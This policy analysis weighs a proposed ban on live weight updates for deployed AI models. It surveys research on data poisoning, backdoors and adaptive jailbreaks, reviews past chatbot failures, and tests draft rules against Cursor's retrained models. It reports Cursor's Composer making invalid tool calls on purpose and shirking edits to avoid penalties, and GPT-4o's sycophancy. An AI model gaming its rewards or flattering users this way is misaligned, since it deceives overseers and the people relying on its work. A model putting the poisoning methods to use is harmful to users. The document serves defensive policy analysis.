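Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. With the researchers' values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean examples. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results and fits the finding that no German appeared when the researchers removed the names. The closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72 per cent isn't evidence for the formula, because the constants are illustrative.

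The effect was similar but weaker for harmful traits. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model following an instruction to game the test that graded its work. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When clean examples made up four fifths of the training set, the rate was 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5 per cent, so a release test using only ordinary instructions would have missed the change.

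The experiments used small models and artificial datasets, and the poison came from another model's output or from prepared datasets, which ordinary users don't control. Still, the result counts against filters that inspect items one at a time, which a system that learns in real time would have to rely on. A developer who trains in batches can at least test the model trained on the full mixture, but won't see the problem without trying the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as unique templates, before mixing sources, but they haven't tested this.

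#### Poison that arrives before the users do

Some attacks enter through the code or the starting weights. In early work on small image classifiers, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in the first of five tasks. All three had stopped working after the model learned two or three more tasks. The researchers then designed two that lasted, with success rates mostly above 90 per cent across six methods of continual learning. One requires the attacker to tamper with the code that calculates the error during training, and the other requires control over the training of a whole task. Ordinary users of the product have no such access, so a ban on learning from use would not stop these attacks.

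The failures of the three older backdoors deserve as much attention from regulators as the successes of the new ones. They show that continued training can accidentally remove a backdoor that freezing the model would preserve.

Continued training can also activate hidden behaviour. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which a released model behaves safely until a later developer fine-tunes it on harmless data. Retesting the model after fine-tuning might reveal the behaviour. The proposed ban would require that retest only if the fine-tuning data came from use of a deployed product, and much fine-tuning data doesn't.

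Developers also retrain the filters that block dangerous requests. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker who poisoned 1 per cent of a filter's training data could make it miss most harmful requests of a chosen kind. A ban that covered only the main model would not prevent this attack. Extending the ban to filters would slow the updates developers rely on when a new attack appears.

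### Attacks that need live updates

The attack in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) exploits the order in which a live system learns. Altered data first make the model unstable while leaving its accuracy roughly unchanged. One further batch then causes a sudden drop in accuracy, before anyone monitoring it can react. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) identifies the main difference from ordinary poisoning as the attacker's ability to adapt the data to the model's current state. The attacker loses that ability if the developer shuffles a month of data and trains on it later.

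In the best-known result, a single update cut accuracy from 82 to 28 per cent on a standard set of small photographs. This was in a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute changes to a shared model and send them in, so the attackers could submit altered gradients directly. Attacks on online learning from images did less damage. The final batch lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points when the attackers altered every image during the quiet phase, and by about 2 to 6 when they altered one image in ten. The attackers could also see the model's weights throughout, which people who use a chatbot through a website can't.

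*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of what live updates add for such users. It studies a chat service that adjusts a small adapter after each user message and discards it when the session ends. The attacker sends a prepared series of 12 messages that ends in a harmful request. The researchers ran each of 100 such series twice, once with updates and once with fixed weights. A second model judged whether the final answer was harmful and complete enough to count as a success.

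| Model | Success with fixed weights | Success with live updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 13% | 23% |

The average rise was 13 percentage points. When the attacker could sample ten answers to the final request and needed only one success, the average rose by about 22 points, from 44 to 66 per cent. Most of the rise disappeared if the service still answered the attacker's messages but trained on unrelated text, or on harmless text about the same topic.

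The adapter lasted only one session, so it affected no other user. In that respect the experiment is closer to an ordinary jailbreak (prompting that gets around a model's refusals) than to an attack on all users. Feng and colleagues didn't test a service that kept the adapter or merged many users' adapters into a shared model, where the problem would be more serious.

### What the defences cost

A separate safety model that screened incoming messages flagged all 100 series in this attack before the final request. A detector that looked for signs of unsafe adaptation in the model's perplexity missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B. Screening was easy here, though, because the messages openly approached a harmful subject. A filter for dangerous topics would not flag a false claim about a company or a good rating for sloppy code.

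Another defence caps the size of each update. In the federated simulation by Pang and colleagues, a tight cap kept accuracy at 81 per cent after the final batch, compared with 28 per cent under a loose one, but it also slowed ordinary learning. The running average shows why smaller updates have both effects. With a step size of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the estimate reaches only 0.13 after 300 steps, but it would follow a change in the honest data just as slowly. The poison would still bring the estimate to 0.5 eventually.

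#### Checking claims before the model learns them

In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) measured the drawbacks of several checks side by side. Their system reads a stream of short factual claims and trains an adapter on the ones it accepts. In the main comparison, the stream contains 400 true facts about invented people and 171 lies. Some of the lies are about other details of the same people's lives, on which the model has no prior information, and the rest are false versions of real facts it has already learned. Some runs add 100 true updates to facts the model learned earlier but that have since changed.

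Some recent methods for continual learning favour surprising text, meaning text to which the model assigns a low probability. This avoids training the model on what it has already learned, but it is a poor way to keep out false claims. A false version of a known fact is surprising because it contradicts what the model has learned. The learner that selected claims by surprise absorbed 99 to 100 per cent of these falsehoods, while one that selected the same number of claims at random absorbed 89 per cent.

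Metales and Grabenheinrich then added three checks on individual claims:

- A judge, usually another language model, has to approve the claim.
- A prior check compares the claim with the original model's own answer, and holds the claim back if it is much less probable. The threshold corresponds to roughly 400 times less probable per token (a word or part of a word).
- A trusted source can rescue a claim that the prior check has held back, if it says the same thing.

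The table shows the results for the smallest of the three models, with sources available for half of the claims. The simulated judge gives the right verdict 90 per cent of the time. The real judge is phi4, an open language model.

| Checks | Lies per 1,000 claims learned | True new facts learned | True updates learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 257 | 77% | 99% |
| Simulated judge | 44 | 81% | 90% |
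| Simulated judge and prior check | 32 | 60% | 24% |
| Simulated judge, prior check and sources | 24 | 72% | 62% |
| phi4 | 23 | 55% | 19% |
| phi4 and prior check | 16 | 40% | 7% |
| phi4, prior check and sources | 9 | 54% | 47% |

The real judge let in few lies, mainly because it was strict. It rejected every true new fact that came without a source and 70 per cent of the true updates that came with one, although it was told that any source it received was correct. A stronger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved only about 1 per cent of the lies but rejected about half of the true claims, almost exactly the half without sources. Systems like these are safe from most lies because they learn little that isn't already in a trusted document, so a developer might do as well to let the model look the document up.

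The prior check has a different weakness: it flags claims that contradict what the model has already learned, whether or not those claims are true. It held back 77 per cent of lies about known facts and 75 per cent of genuine updates. An attacker who can run the same model can also test lies in advance and send only the ones that will pass.

Sources helped as long as the attacker couldn't forge them. When Metales and Grabenheinrich planted matching sources for 30 per cent of the lies about known facts, the full system learned 65 lies per 1,000 claims, compared with 41 for the simulated judge alone in the same runs, so the extra safeguard had made the system easier to poison. This matters for a model that treats web pages as evidence, because an attacker can publish web pages.

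#### Testing and rolling back

Many proposals for safer updating depend on regression tests. After each update, the developer asks the model a fixed set of questions and restores the previous checkpoint if the answers have become worse. Metales and Grabenheinrich used such a test as their main safety check and found it disappointing. With a judge that was right 70 per cent of the time, lies made up 15.3 per cent of the learned claims without the test and 14.7 per cent with it. The share of true new facts that the model learned fell from 67 to 40 per cent. The test slowed the poisoning only by slowing all learning, because it rejected true and false claims together.

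A lie about one fact barely changes a model's answers about unrelated facts, and the test contained only unrelated facts. Questions closely related to each incoming claim might work better, but the researchers didn't try them. The models had at most 3 billion weights and learned only single-sentence facts, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a large assistant. The test's weakness probably will, because the attack is targeted. The evaluation that a ban would require has the same weakness, since a poisoned checkpoint will pass a standard safety test that doesn't cover the planted topic.

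Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest a slower alternative, which is still untested. New claims would stay in an erasable memory, with a record of their sources, and the developer would write them into the weights only after enough independent sources had confirmed them. Copies of the same report wouldn't count as independent. A scheme like this would fit within a ban on online updates, provided the developer also tested each new checkpoint and decided whether to release it.

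### How much of the risk a ban would remove

No experiment measures poisoning risk across real products, so any overall estimate is a judgement. The best starting point is the set of matched sessions run by Feng and colleagues. Attacks succeeded in 47 per cent of the sessions with live updates and 34 per cent of those without, so freezing the weights would have prevented a little over a quarter of the successes. With ten attempts at the final answer, it would have prevented about a third. For the two models that resisted the attack best when frozen, the share prevented was around half with a single answer, which suggests that a ban could matter more for well-defended models. These figures cover users attacking their own sessions and do not directly measure attacks on a shared model.

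A ban would also stop attacks that depend on the order and timing of updates, like the one by Pang and colleagues. Few ordinary users could carry out such an attack, so preventing these attacks reduces the risk less than the large drop in accuracy suggests.

A ban on online weight updates would not stop the attacks through ratings, the 250 planted documents, the diluted poison or the tampered code, because all of these work when a developer trains periodically. For data collected from use, the ban would add an evaluation before release. An evaluation has a fair chance of catching a broad change, such as a coding assistant that now writes insecure connections in most of its solutions, but very little chance of catching a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. The rule as worded sets no minimum interval between releases. Cursor already ships tested checkpoints as often as every five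 hours, which leaves little time to investigate suspicious accounts.

Banning online updates also has drawbacks. A poisoned model that is frozen stays poisoned until the next release, whereas further training on honest data might have weakened the poison. Its outdated facts also go uncorrected for longer. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a model and found that online reinforcement learning was the most effective at replacing outdated facts, although noisy rewards easily disrupted it.

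The effect of a ban on poisoning depends largely on what developers do with user data once they can't learn from it live. If they stop training on it altogether, attackers can no longer poison the weights through ratings and conversations, only through the web, outside contractors and the software supply chain. Developers are more likely to keep collecting the data and train on it every week, as the market leaders do now. Attackers would then mostly just have to wait, and the ban would probably remove less than a quarter of the risk of poisoned weights and none of the risk of poisoned memory stores. Most of the reduction would come from the extra time for screening, which developers would have to use to check where the training data came from as well as how the finished model behaves.

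## What past chatbot failures show

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in March 2016 after about 16 hours of public use. By then, Tay had praised Hitler, and the usual explanation is that it learned this from the people who talked to it. Tay and five later failures offer a rough test of the proposed ban, which would have stopped any failure that came through live weight updates but made little difference to the others.

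Chatbot failures can have several other causes. A developer may train a bad habit into a new version and release it. A chatbot may draw on stored text that nobody cleaned. The fault may also lie in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. Or it may lie in a scripted function, a hand-written rule that produces a reply without any learning.

| Case | Date | How long it lasted | Channel | Would the ban have prevented it? |
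|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | March 2016 | About 16 hours | Scripted "repeat after me" function for many of the worst tweets; unknown for the rest | Mostly no |
| Lee Luda (Scatter Lab) | December 2020 to January 2021 | Under a month | Database of real people's messages | No |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | Reported within days of launch | Weights trained before launch, plus web search | No |
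| GPT-4o sycophancy (OpenAI) | April 2025 | About five days | Periodic training, partly on user ratings | No: OpenAI tested and approved the update |
| Grok's antisemitic posts (xAI) | July 2025 | 16 hours | Instructions, and users' posts in the model's input | No |
| Goblins (OpenAI) | November 2025 to April 2026 | At least five months | Periodic training on OpenAI's own reward | No |

### How much of Tay's behaviour was learned

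Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services, as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. The company first blamed Tay's offensive tweets on learning. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," it said in a statement that Ingram (2016) quoted the next day. A day later, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, which it did not identify.

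Outsiders found a likely candidate in the public tweets. If a user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed and then posted whatever the user typed next. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by the doctoral student Russell Thomas, reconstructs the day from Twitter and the message board 4chan. Users of the board opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 and spent nearly six hours goading it, mostly at random. They got some laughs but, in Thomas's reading, did no lasting damage. At about 16:50 a user found the phrase by chance, and five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan.

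Thomas at first believed that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system and was resurfacing in other conversations, which would have been real poisoning. He looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim on the same page. But he could search only tweets that were still public, and Microsoft had been deleting them, so his search doesn't rule out poisoning. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, goes further, concluding from a review of tens of thousands of tweets that dictation was almost always behind the objectionable ones. It includes only a small, non-random sample of those tweets, so its conclusion is an informed impression that others can't check.

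Users did not dictate all of Tay's bad tweets. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". CNN (2016) reported that users had also found a way to trick the bot into agreeing with hateful remarks. A news report preserved in the AI Incident Database gives two undictated replies about Caitlyn Jenner, one calling her a hero and the other denying that she was a woman. Contradictory answers like these look more like fragments of different people's tweets than opinions the bot had learned from trolls. Microsoft had built Tay partly by "mining relevant public data", according to Fortune (2016), so some of the nastiness may have been in the system before anybody talked to it.

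The public still doesn't know what Tay's "learning" involved. Microsoft told users that the bot got smarter the more they chatted with it. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* adds that Tay could keep a profile of a user's nickname, favourite food and relationship status, and that Microsoft might retain anonymised conversations for up to a year. That description would fit gradient steps on live weights, a searchable store of old chats, or a plan to collect data for a later version equally well. The ban would cover only the gradient steps. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version, called Tay a search engine with no AI in it.

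Even the origin of Tay's "repeat after me" function is a guess. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced it to ALICE, an old open-source library of chatbot rules. But the version of ALICE he tried echoed text after "repeat this" and returned only three dots for "repeat after me", so the match is suggestive at best.

The common claim that Tay was corrupted by what it learned from users is much stronger than the evidence. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Tay as a case in which attackers used the "repeat after me" function to skew the data the bot learned from. They may have done so, but the public support for this is Microsoft's general statements about learning. Much of the scandal came from tweets that users dictated, and a bot with frozen weights and the same function would have posted those too. The case does show that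 strangers will attack a public chatbot within hours of its launch, which a regulator should assume anyway.

A much more obscure bot is a better example of the danger. Thomas quotes a developer who posted on the forum Hacker News as "bitshepard" and whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. From the logs, the cause appeared to be one vitriolic user. The developer left the bot running to see whether it would recover, and after a few months of other conversation it was much less racist, with occasional relapses. This is one person's story about a hobby project whose learning method he didn't describe. Still, in his account, hostile input from one person affected what the bot later said to others, which nobody could find in Tay's record. Later conversation then partly repaired the damage, as honest data can do in a simple online learner.

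### Collecting from hostile users without learning live

Meta took a more cautious approach with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it opened to the American public in August 2022. The company collected conversations and feedback for later training, but the weights stayed fixed while people talked to the bot. Within days, reporters still got it to claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election and to repeat antisemitic stereotypes. The bot could search the web, so any of these remarks might have come from its original training or from a page it had just found. The ban would not have prevented either, because neither involves learning from users.

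Meta's research on hostile users is more useful to a regulator than the scandal was. Da Ju and three colleagues at Meta studied how to train a chatbot on feedback from both helpful people and trolls. They compared filters that judge each message separately with filters that judge each user across many messages. The filters that judged users generally worked better, because a troll tends to misbehave repeatedly and an ambiguous message is easier to interpret alongside others from the same account.

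This adds to the case for screening data in batches, since a live learner has to decide whether to learn from a new account's first message with no earlier messages from that account to compare it to. Batch screening helps less if attackers open many accounts or behave well most of the time.

### Failures in stored text and instructions

Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, gave its chatbot Lee Luda the persona of a 20-year-old student. The bot attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month, and complaints about racist, homophobic and ableist remarks followed in early January 2021. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January and announced its sanctions on 28 April.

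According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the commission found that Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. The company had put another 100 million messages, written by women in their twenties, into a database from which Luda chose its replies. An offensive reply from Luda was therefore probably a message that a woman had once sent to someone else.

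The commission's findings concern privacy and don't trace the hateful remarks to a cause, but they do show that Luda's sentences came from messages Scatter Lab had gathered through two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. The apps' terms mentioned "new service development", which the commission ruled did not amount to consent. Because the data came from other products, the ban would not have covered the training or the reply database, or required a test.

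Ordinary privacy law applied, without any special rule about learning. The commission found eight violations and fined the developer 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the violations included keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts. The fine was roughly 15 US cents for each person whose messages were used in training, which is too little to be much of a deterrent.

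Grok's failure in July 2025 also came through text. xAI's chatbot answers people on the social network X, and on 8 July it began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The company later apologised and blamed a software update "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and, by xAI's account in The Post Millennial (2025), restored instructions the company had retired. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the old code made Grok susceptible to posts already on X, including extremist ones.

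So people's posts did change how the bot behaved, much as in the popular story about Tay, but they did so as part of the model's input, which required no weight updates.

xAI had an obvious interest in clearing its model, and two facts complicate its account. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that over the 4 July weekend the company had changed Grok's published instructions to encourage "politically incorrect" claims, before the update it later blamed. And on 12 July xAI's owner, Elon Musk, complained that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative (2025) reproduces the post). That fits badly with "independent". The likeliest reading is that the instructions and the original training both contributed. Either way the weights dated from before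 the incident, and the verdict on the ban doesn't change.

### Failures that passed a release decision

The GPT-4o case is the most awkward one for the ban, because OpenAI did roughly what the ban would require. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update that made ChatGPT's main model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

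OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. The company trains a model using a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer to be agreed with. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published no test of what would have happened without the ratings.

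OpenAI then tested the update before release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of ordinary users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI's managers weighed the experts' unease against the good results and released the model.

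The ban requires a separate evaluation and a release decision. OpenAI had both in April 2025 and they didn't help, so merely requiring an evaluation would have changed nothing. One reason is that the evaluation was less separate from training than it looked. Thumbs-up ratings helped train the model, and they were also among the measures OpenAI used to judge the trial with live users. The trial was therefore partly testing whether the model pleased people, which it had been trained to do. To guard against this failure, a regulator would need to check what an evaluation measures and whether the training data has already influenced the result.

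The case also gives some support to the ban. User approval pushed a leading model in a bad direction, which is the mechanism behind the worry about CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that gives way to pushback. A model learning live from the same reward would have gone the same way, and no expert would have had the chance to say that it felt off. OpenAI overruled the experts who said so in this case, but it has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

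OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest public account of a habit spreading through a model's weights, and the case has no connection with user ratings. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI looked into the increase and wasn't much alarmed, but a few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins had become very common.

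ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This setting produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as all other settings combined. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of this. The rest came from training. OpenAI had built a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

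The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop: training rewarded some answers that mentioned goblins, the model produced more of them, and the company reused some of the model's answers as examples for further training. Each round strengthened the habit and made it less dependent on the Nerdy instructions.

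Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the goblins as an example of how changing one tendency can alter another, and argue that continual learning would give such effects more opportunity to develop. That seems right. A customer's odd preference could spread beyond one setting in the same way, and some preferences would do more harm than a fondness for goblins. But the fondness for goblins spread during periodic training, on a reward that OpenAI designed. The ban applies only to data from a product's use, so it would not have covered that reward.

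### Few deployments, few failures

None of the six cases is a confirmed failure of live weight updates. A defender of the ban could reasonably reply that hardly anybody has deployed such updates in a widely used product. Even Cursor tests its frequent checkpoints before releasing them, so a bad checkpoint would have come through a process the ban might allow.

A clean record from only a few companies is weak evidence of safety. Suppose three companies had each run a live-learning assistant for a year without a serious failure. Even if each had a 60 per cent chance of failure, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, so the result would be unlikely but not absurd. A clean year at thirty companies would be evidence against a much smaller risk, because even if each had only a 10 per cent chance of failure, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.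 Nobody has data on even three such companies.

Famous failures are also a skewed sample, because they tend to be quick, public and easy to capture in a screenshot. If a model that adapts to each customer slowly became worse at refusing one kind of request, many private conversations would go slightly differently, and there might be no incident to report. Explanations of these failures are skewed too, because most come from the companies responsible.

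This reply defends the ban against the charge that it targets an imaginary danger, but evidence that the danger is real still has to come from laboratory work on poisoning and fine-tuning. The record does show that the other channels (stored text, instructions and ordinary training runs) have all caused public failures in products with large audiences, and a government with limited staff might reasonably start with those.

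### How fast failures spread, and how fast companies fixed them

The fastest failures in the table came from text and scripts. Trolls published instructions for using Tay's echo function five minutes after finding it. Grok went wrong within a day of a change to its code. A company can make such an edit without training anything, and it takes effect for everyone at once. OpenAI's sycophantic update took two days to roll out, and the company took about two more to recognise the problem, while the goblins took months. A rule that covers only weights would therefore leave the quickest route to a public failure unregulated.

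Text is also the quickest part of a chatbot to repair. xAI removed the faulty code after 16 hours, although Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes that people could still chat with Grok privately after its public account was frozen. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday night, which immediately reduced the flattery. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company was trying not to break anything else.

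That rollback was possible because OpenAI had kept an earlier version and knew which update was to blame. The goblins were harder to remove. OpenAI thinks the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, so it isn't obvious which version would have been free of it. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI resorted to telling the model to avoid them in its instructions for the coding tool Codex.

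A live learner would combine the worst of these two cases. Its weights could change as fast as a prompt does, and a slow-growing habit would leave no obvious point to roll back to. Numbered versions with a test record shorten the search for that point, which is the best argument for the ban in all the cases covered here. But the search can still be long. OpenAI had numbered versions throughout, and it still took about five months to explain a habit that anyone could spot by searching for one word.

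The ban would not have slowed any of the repairs that worked quickly. Companies edited instructions, removed code, switched a bot off or went back to a model they had already released, and none of them needed to rush out untested weights. This is some reason to doubt that a ban would often need its exception for urgent repairs, at least while companies can stop the worst failures by going back to the previous model.

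## Wording the rule and testing it on hard cases

The proposed ban is one sentence long, and a developer's lawyers would examine every word. They would ask whether "weights" includes an adapter, and whether a checkpoint that replaces another after five hours is a changed model or a new one. The answers determine which products are illegal, so a drafter needs to test the wording on real systems first.

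### Three drafts

Rule A, the freeze:

> Once an advanced AI model enters service, nobody may change its weights. A developer may replace the model with a new, separately numbered version.

Rule B, the gate:

> A developer may not deploy a model whose weights have been changed by data from use until the changed model has passed a separate evaluation and a named person has decided to release it.

Rule C, the delay:

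> A developer may not put into service weights trained on data from use until 30 days after collecting the newest of those data.

The freeze needs its second sentence because without it nobody could ever release an improvement. The gate is the original proposal plus a named decision-maker. The delay requires no test. It is meant to give the developer time to screen accounts and discard poisoned data, and the 30-day figure is arbitrary. The delay limits how recent the training data can be but not how often the developer releases, so a company could still ship an update every day using month-old data.

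### Cursor's retrained models

Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of two coding models that learn from use. The smaller one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on those decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

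0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to keep quiet unless the chance is above 25 per cent. The version that Cursor made its default in September 2025 offered 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted those it did offer at a 28 per cent higher rate.

This method depends on fast deployment because the update formula works only on suggestions that the current model produced. After each update, Cursor has to deploy the new model to get usable data. A cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues wrote. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in a two-hour cycle. Their account doesn't mention any test before a new checkpoint goes live.

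Composer, the larger model, writes and edits code as an agent. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.

Neither model would break the freeze if Cursor numbered its checkpoints. Cursor replaces one complete set of weights with another, so the weights of each checkpoint never change. The strictest-sounding draft would therefore not restrict the best-documented case of rapid retraining. A drafter could add a minimum lifetime for each version, but that would also delay ordinary bug fixes.

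Under the gate, Tab would be illegal as Cursor described it. Composer is harder to classify. It is tested for worse coding, but Jackson and colleagues describe neither a safety evaluation nor a person who decides whether to deploy it. They write, "If the results are good, we deploy the checkpoint." That could describe a script that releases any model above a certain score, and a court might not consider such a release a decision.

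Cursor's experience also shows how much such tests can miss. The company at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor credits monitoring with catching this second habit, which suggests that the release tests hadn't stopped it. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because users notice when the work isn't done. That is a fair point about an assistant that stops editing code, but it is less reassuring about habits that users like, such as flattery.

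#### Sixty-seven versions

An outside safety evaluation would take much longer than the five hours between versions of Composer. If it takes 14 days (336 hours), Cursor can release about 67 versions before the evaluator reports on the first. At Tab's rate of one version every two hours, it could release 168.

A company under the gate could run 67 evaluations side by side and start another every five hours, which would preserve the pace of releases. But each new checkpoint would then have learned from the data of a model 67 versions older, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older model's data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The company could instead test one version at a time. The data would then come from the model being updated, but the number of updates would fall from about 1,750 a year to 26. Testing one at a time is far cheaper,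 so most companies would probably choose it.

The benefits lost under a ban look modest so far. In a trial on live users, the retrained Composer 1.5 made edits that stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, received 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies and responded 10.3 per cent faster. Retraining on a slower schedule might recover much of these gains.

### Adapters

Exempting small changes, such as those that train less than 1 per cent of a model's weights, would be a mistake, because an adapter can stay under that limit and still substantially change how the model behaves.

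A large model stores many of its weights in square grids. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. A common type of adapter leaves this grid, W, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

effective weights = W + B × A

The number of trained weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour can change. For a rank-8 adapter, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, or 0.39 per cent of the original 16.8 million. But the product B × A is a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid, so the adapter can alter every one of the original connections. Adapters were also enough to weaken refusals in the experiments by Cao and colleagues.

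Personal adapters take up little storage. If a model has 128 such grids, one customer's adapter contains about 8.4 million numbers and takes up 17 megabytes. Adapters for a million customers would take up 17 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The obstacle is testing them all, so the gate would in effect ban adapters that change after every conversation. A company could still test a few hundred adapters for large customers and replace them every few months. Cursor is already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

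If only one person uses an adapter, any bad behavior it learns can't spread to other users, which is a reason to test it less thoroughly. But that person may want the bad behavior. Wilf-Townsend raises the case of a user who permanently erodes a developer's safeguards, whether on purpose or by accident. A lighter test for personal adapters would still have to check that the model refuses harmful requests.

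### Numbers that change during a single answer

In some designs, part of the network keeps learning while the model processes text. Google's Titans, for example, has a memory module, a small network inside the larger one, whose weights change by gradient steps as text comes in. Researchers call these weights "fast weights" and the general approach "test-time training".

These steps follow the same formula as ordinary training. Titans adds gradual forgetting and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

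Read literally, all three drafts would ban this, because a user's text changes a deployed model's weights without a test or a delay. But if the memory resets when the conversation ends, the effect is much like that of a context window.

Some models already in ordinary use are hard to tell apart from this. To save memory, they summarise earlier text in a running grid of numbers, S. For every token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and then updates the grid:

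S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

This update is exactly one gradient step on the error ½‖Sk − v‖², with β as the learning rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a version of it in most of its layers. Engineers usually call S a state, but they could also call it a set of fast weights. A law against changing weights by gradient descent might therefore ban an existing product, or a developer might avoid the law by calling the weights a state.

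Nested Learning, a later proposal from Google, blurs the boundary further by treating a model as a collection of parts that update at different speeds. One part may change with every token, another after thousands of tokens, and another only during pretraining. This architecture has no obvious line between memory and weights, so the drafter has to distinguish them by how long a change lasts and which users it affects. The rule could exempt changes that end with the session, affect no other user and last no more than 24 hours. The time limit matters because an agent's session can run for weeks.

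This exemption would carry a safety risk. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, live updates helped the attackers even though the adapter lasted only one session. But those attackers were corrupting only their own sessions, so the drafter could reasonably accept the risk and rely on ordinary defences against jailbreaks.

#### Trained caches

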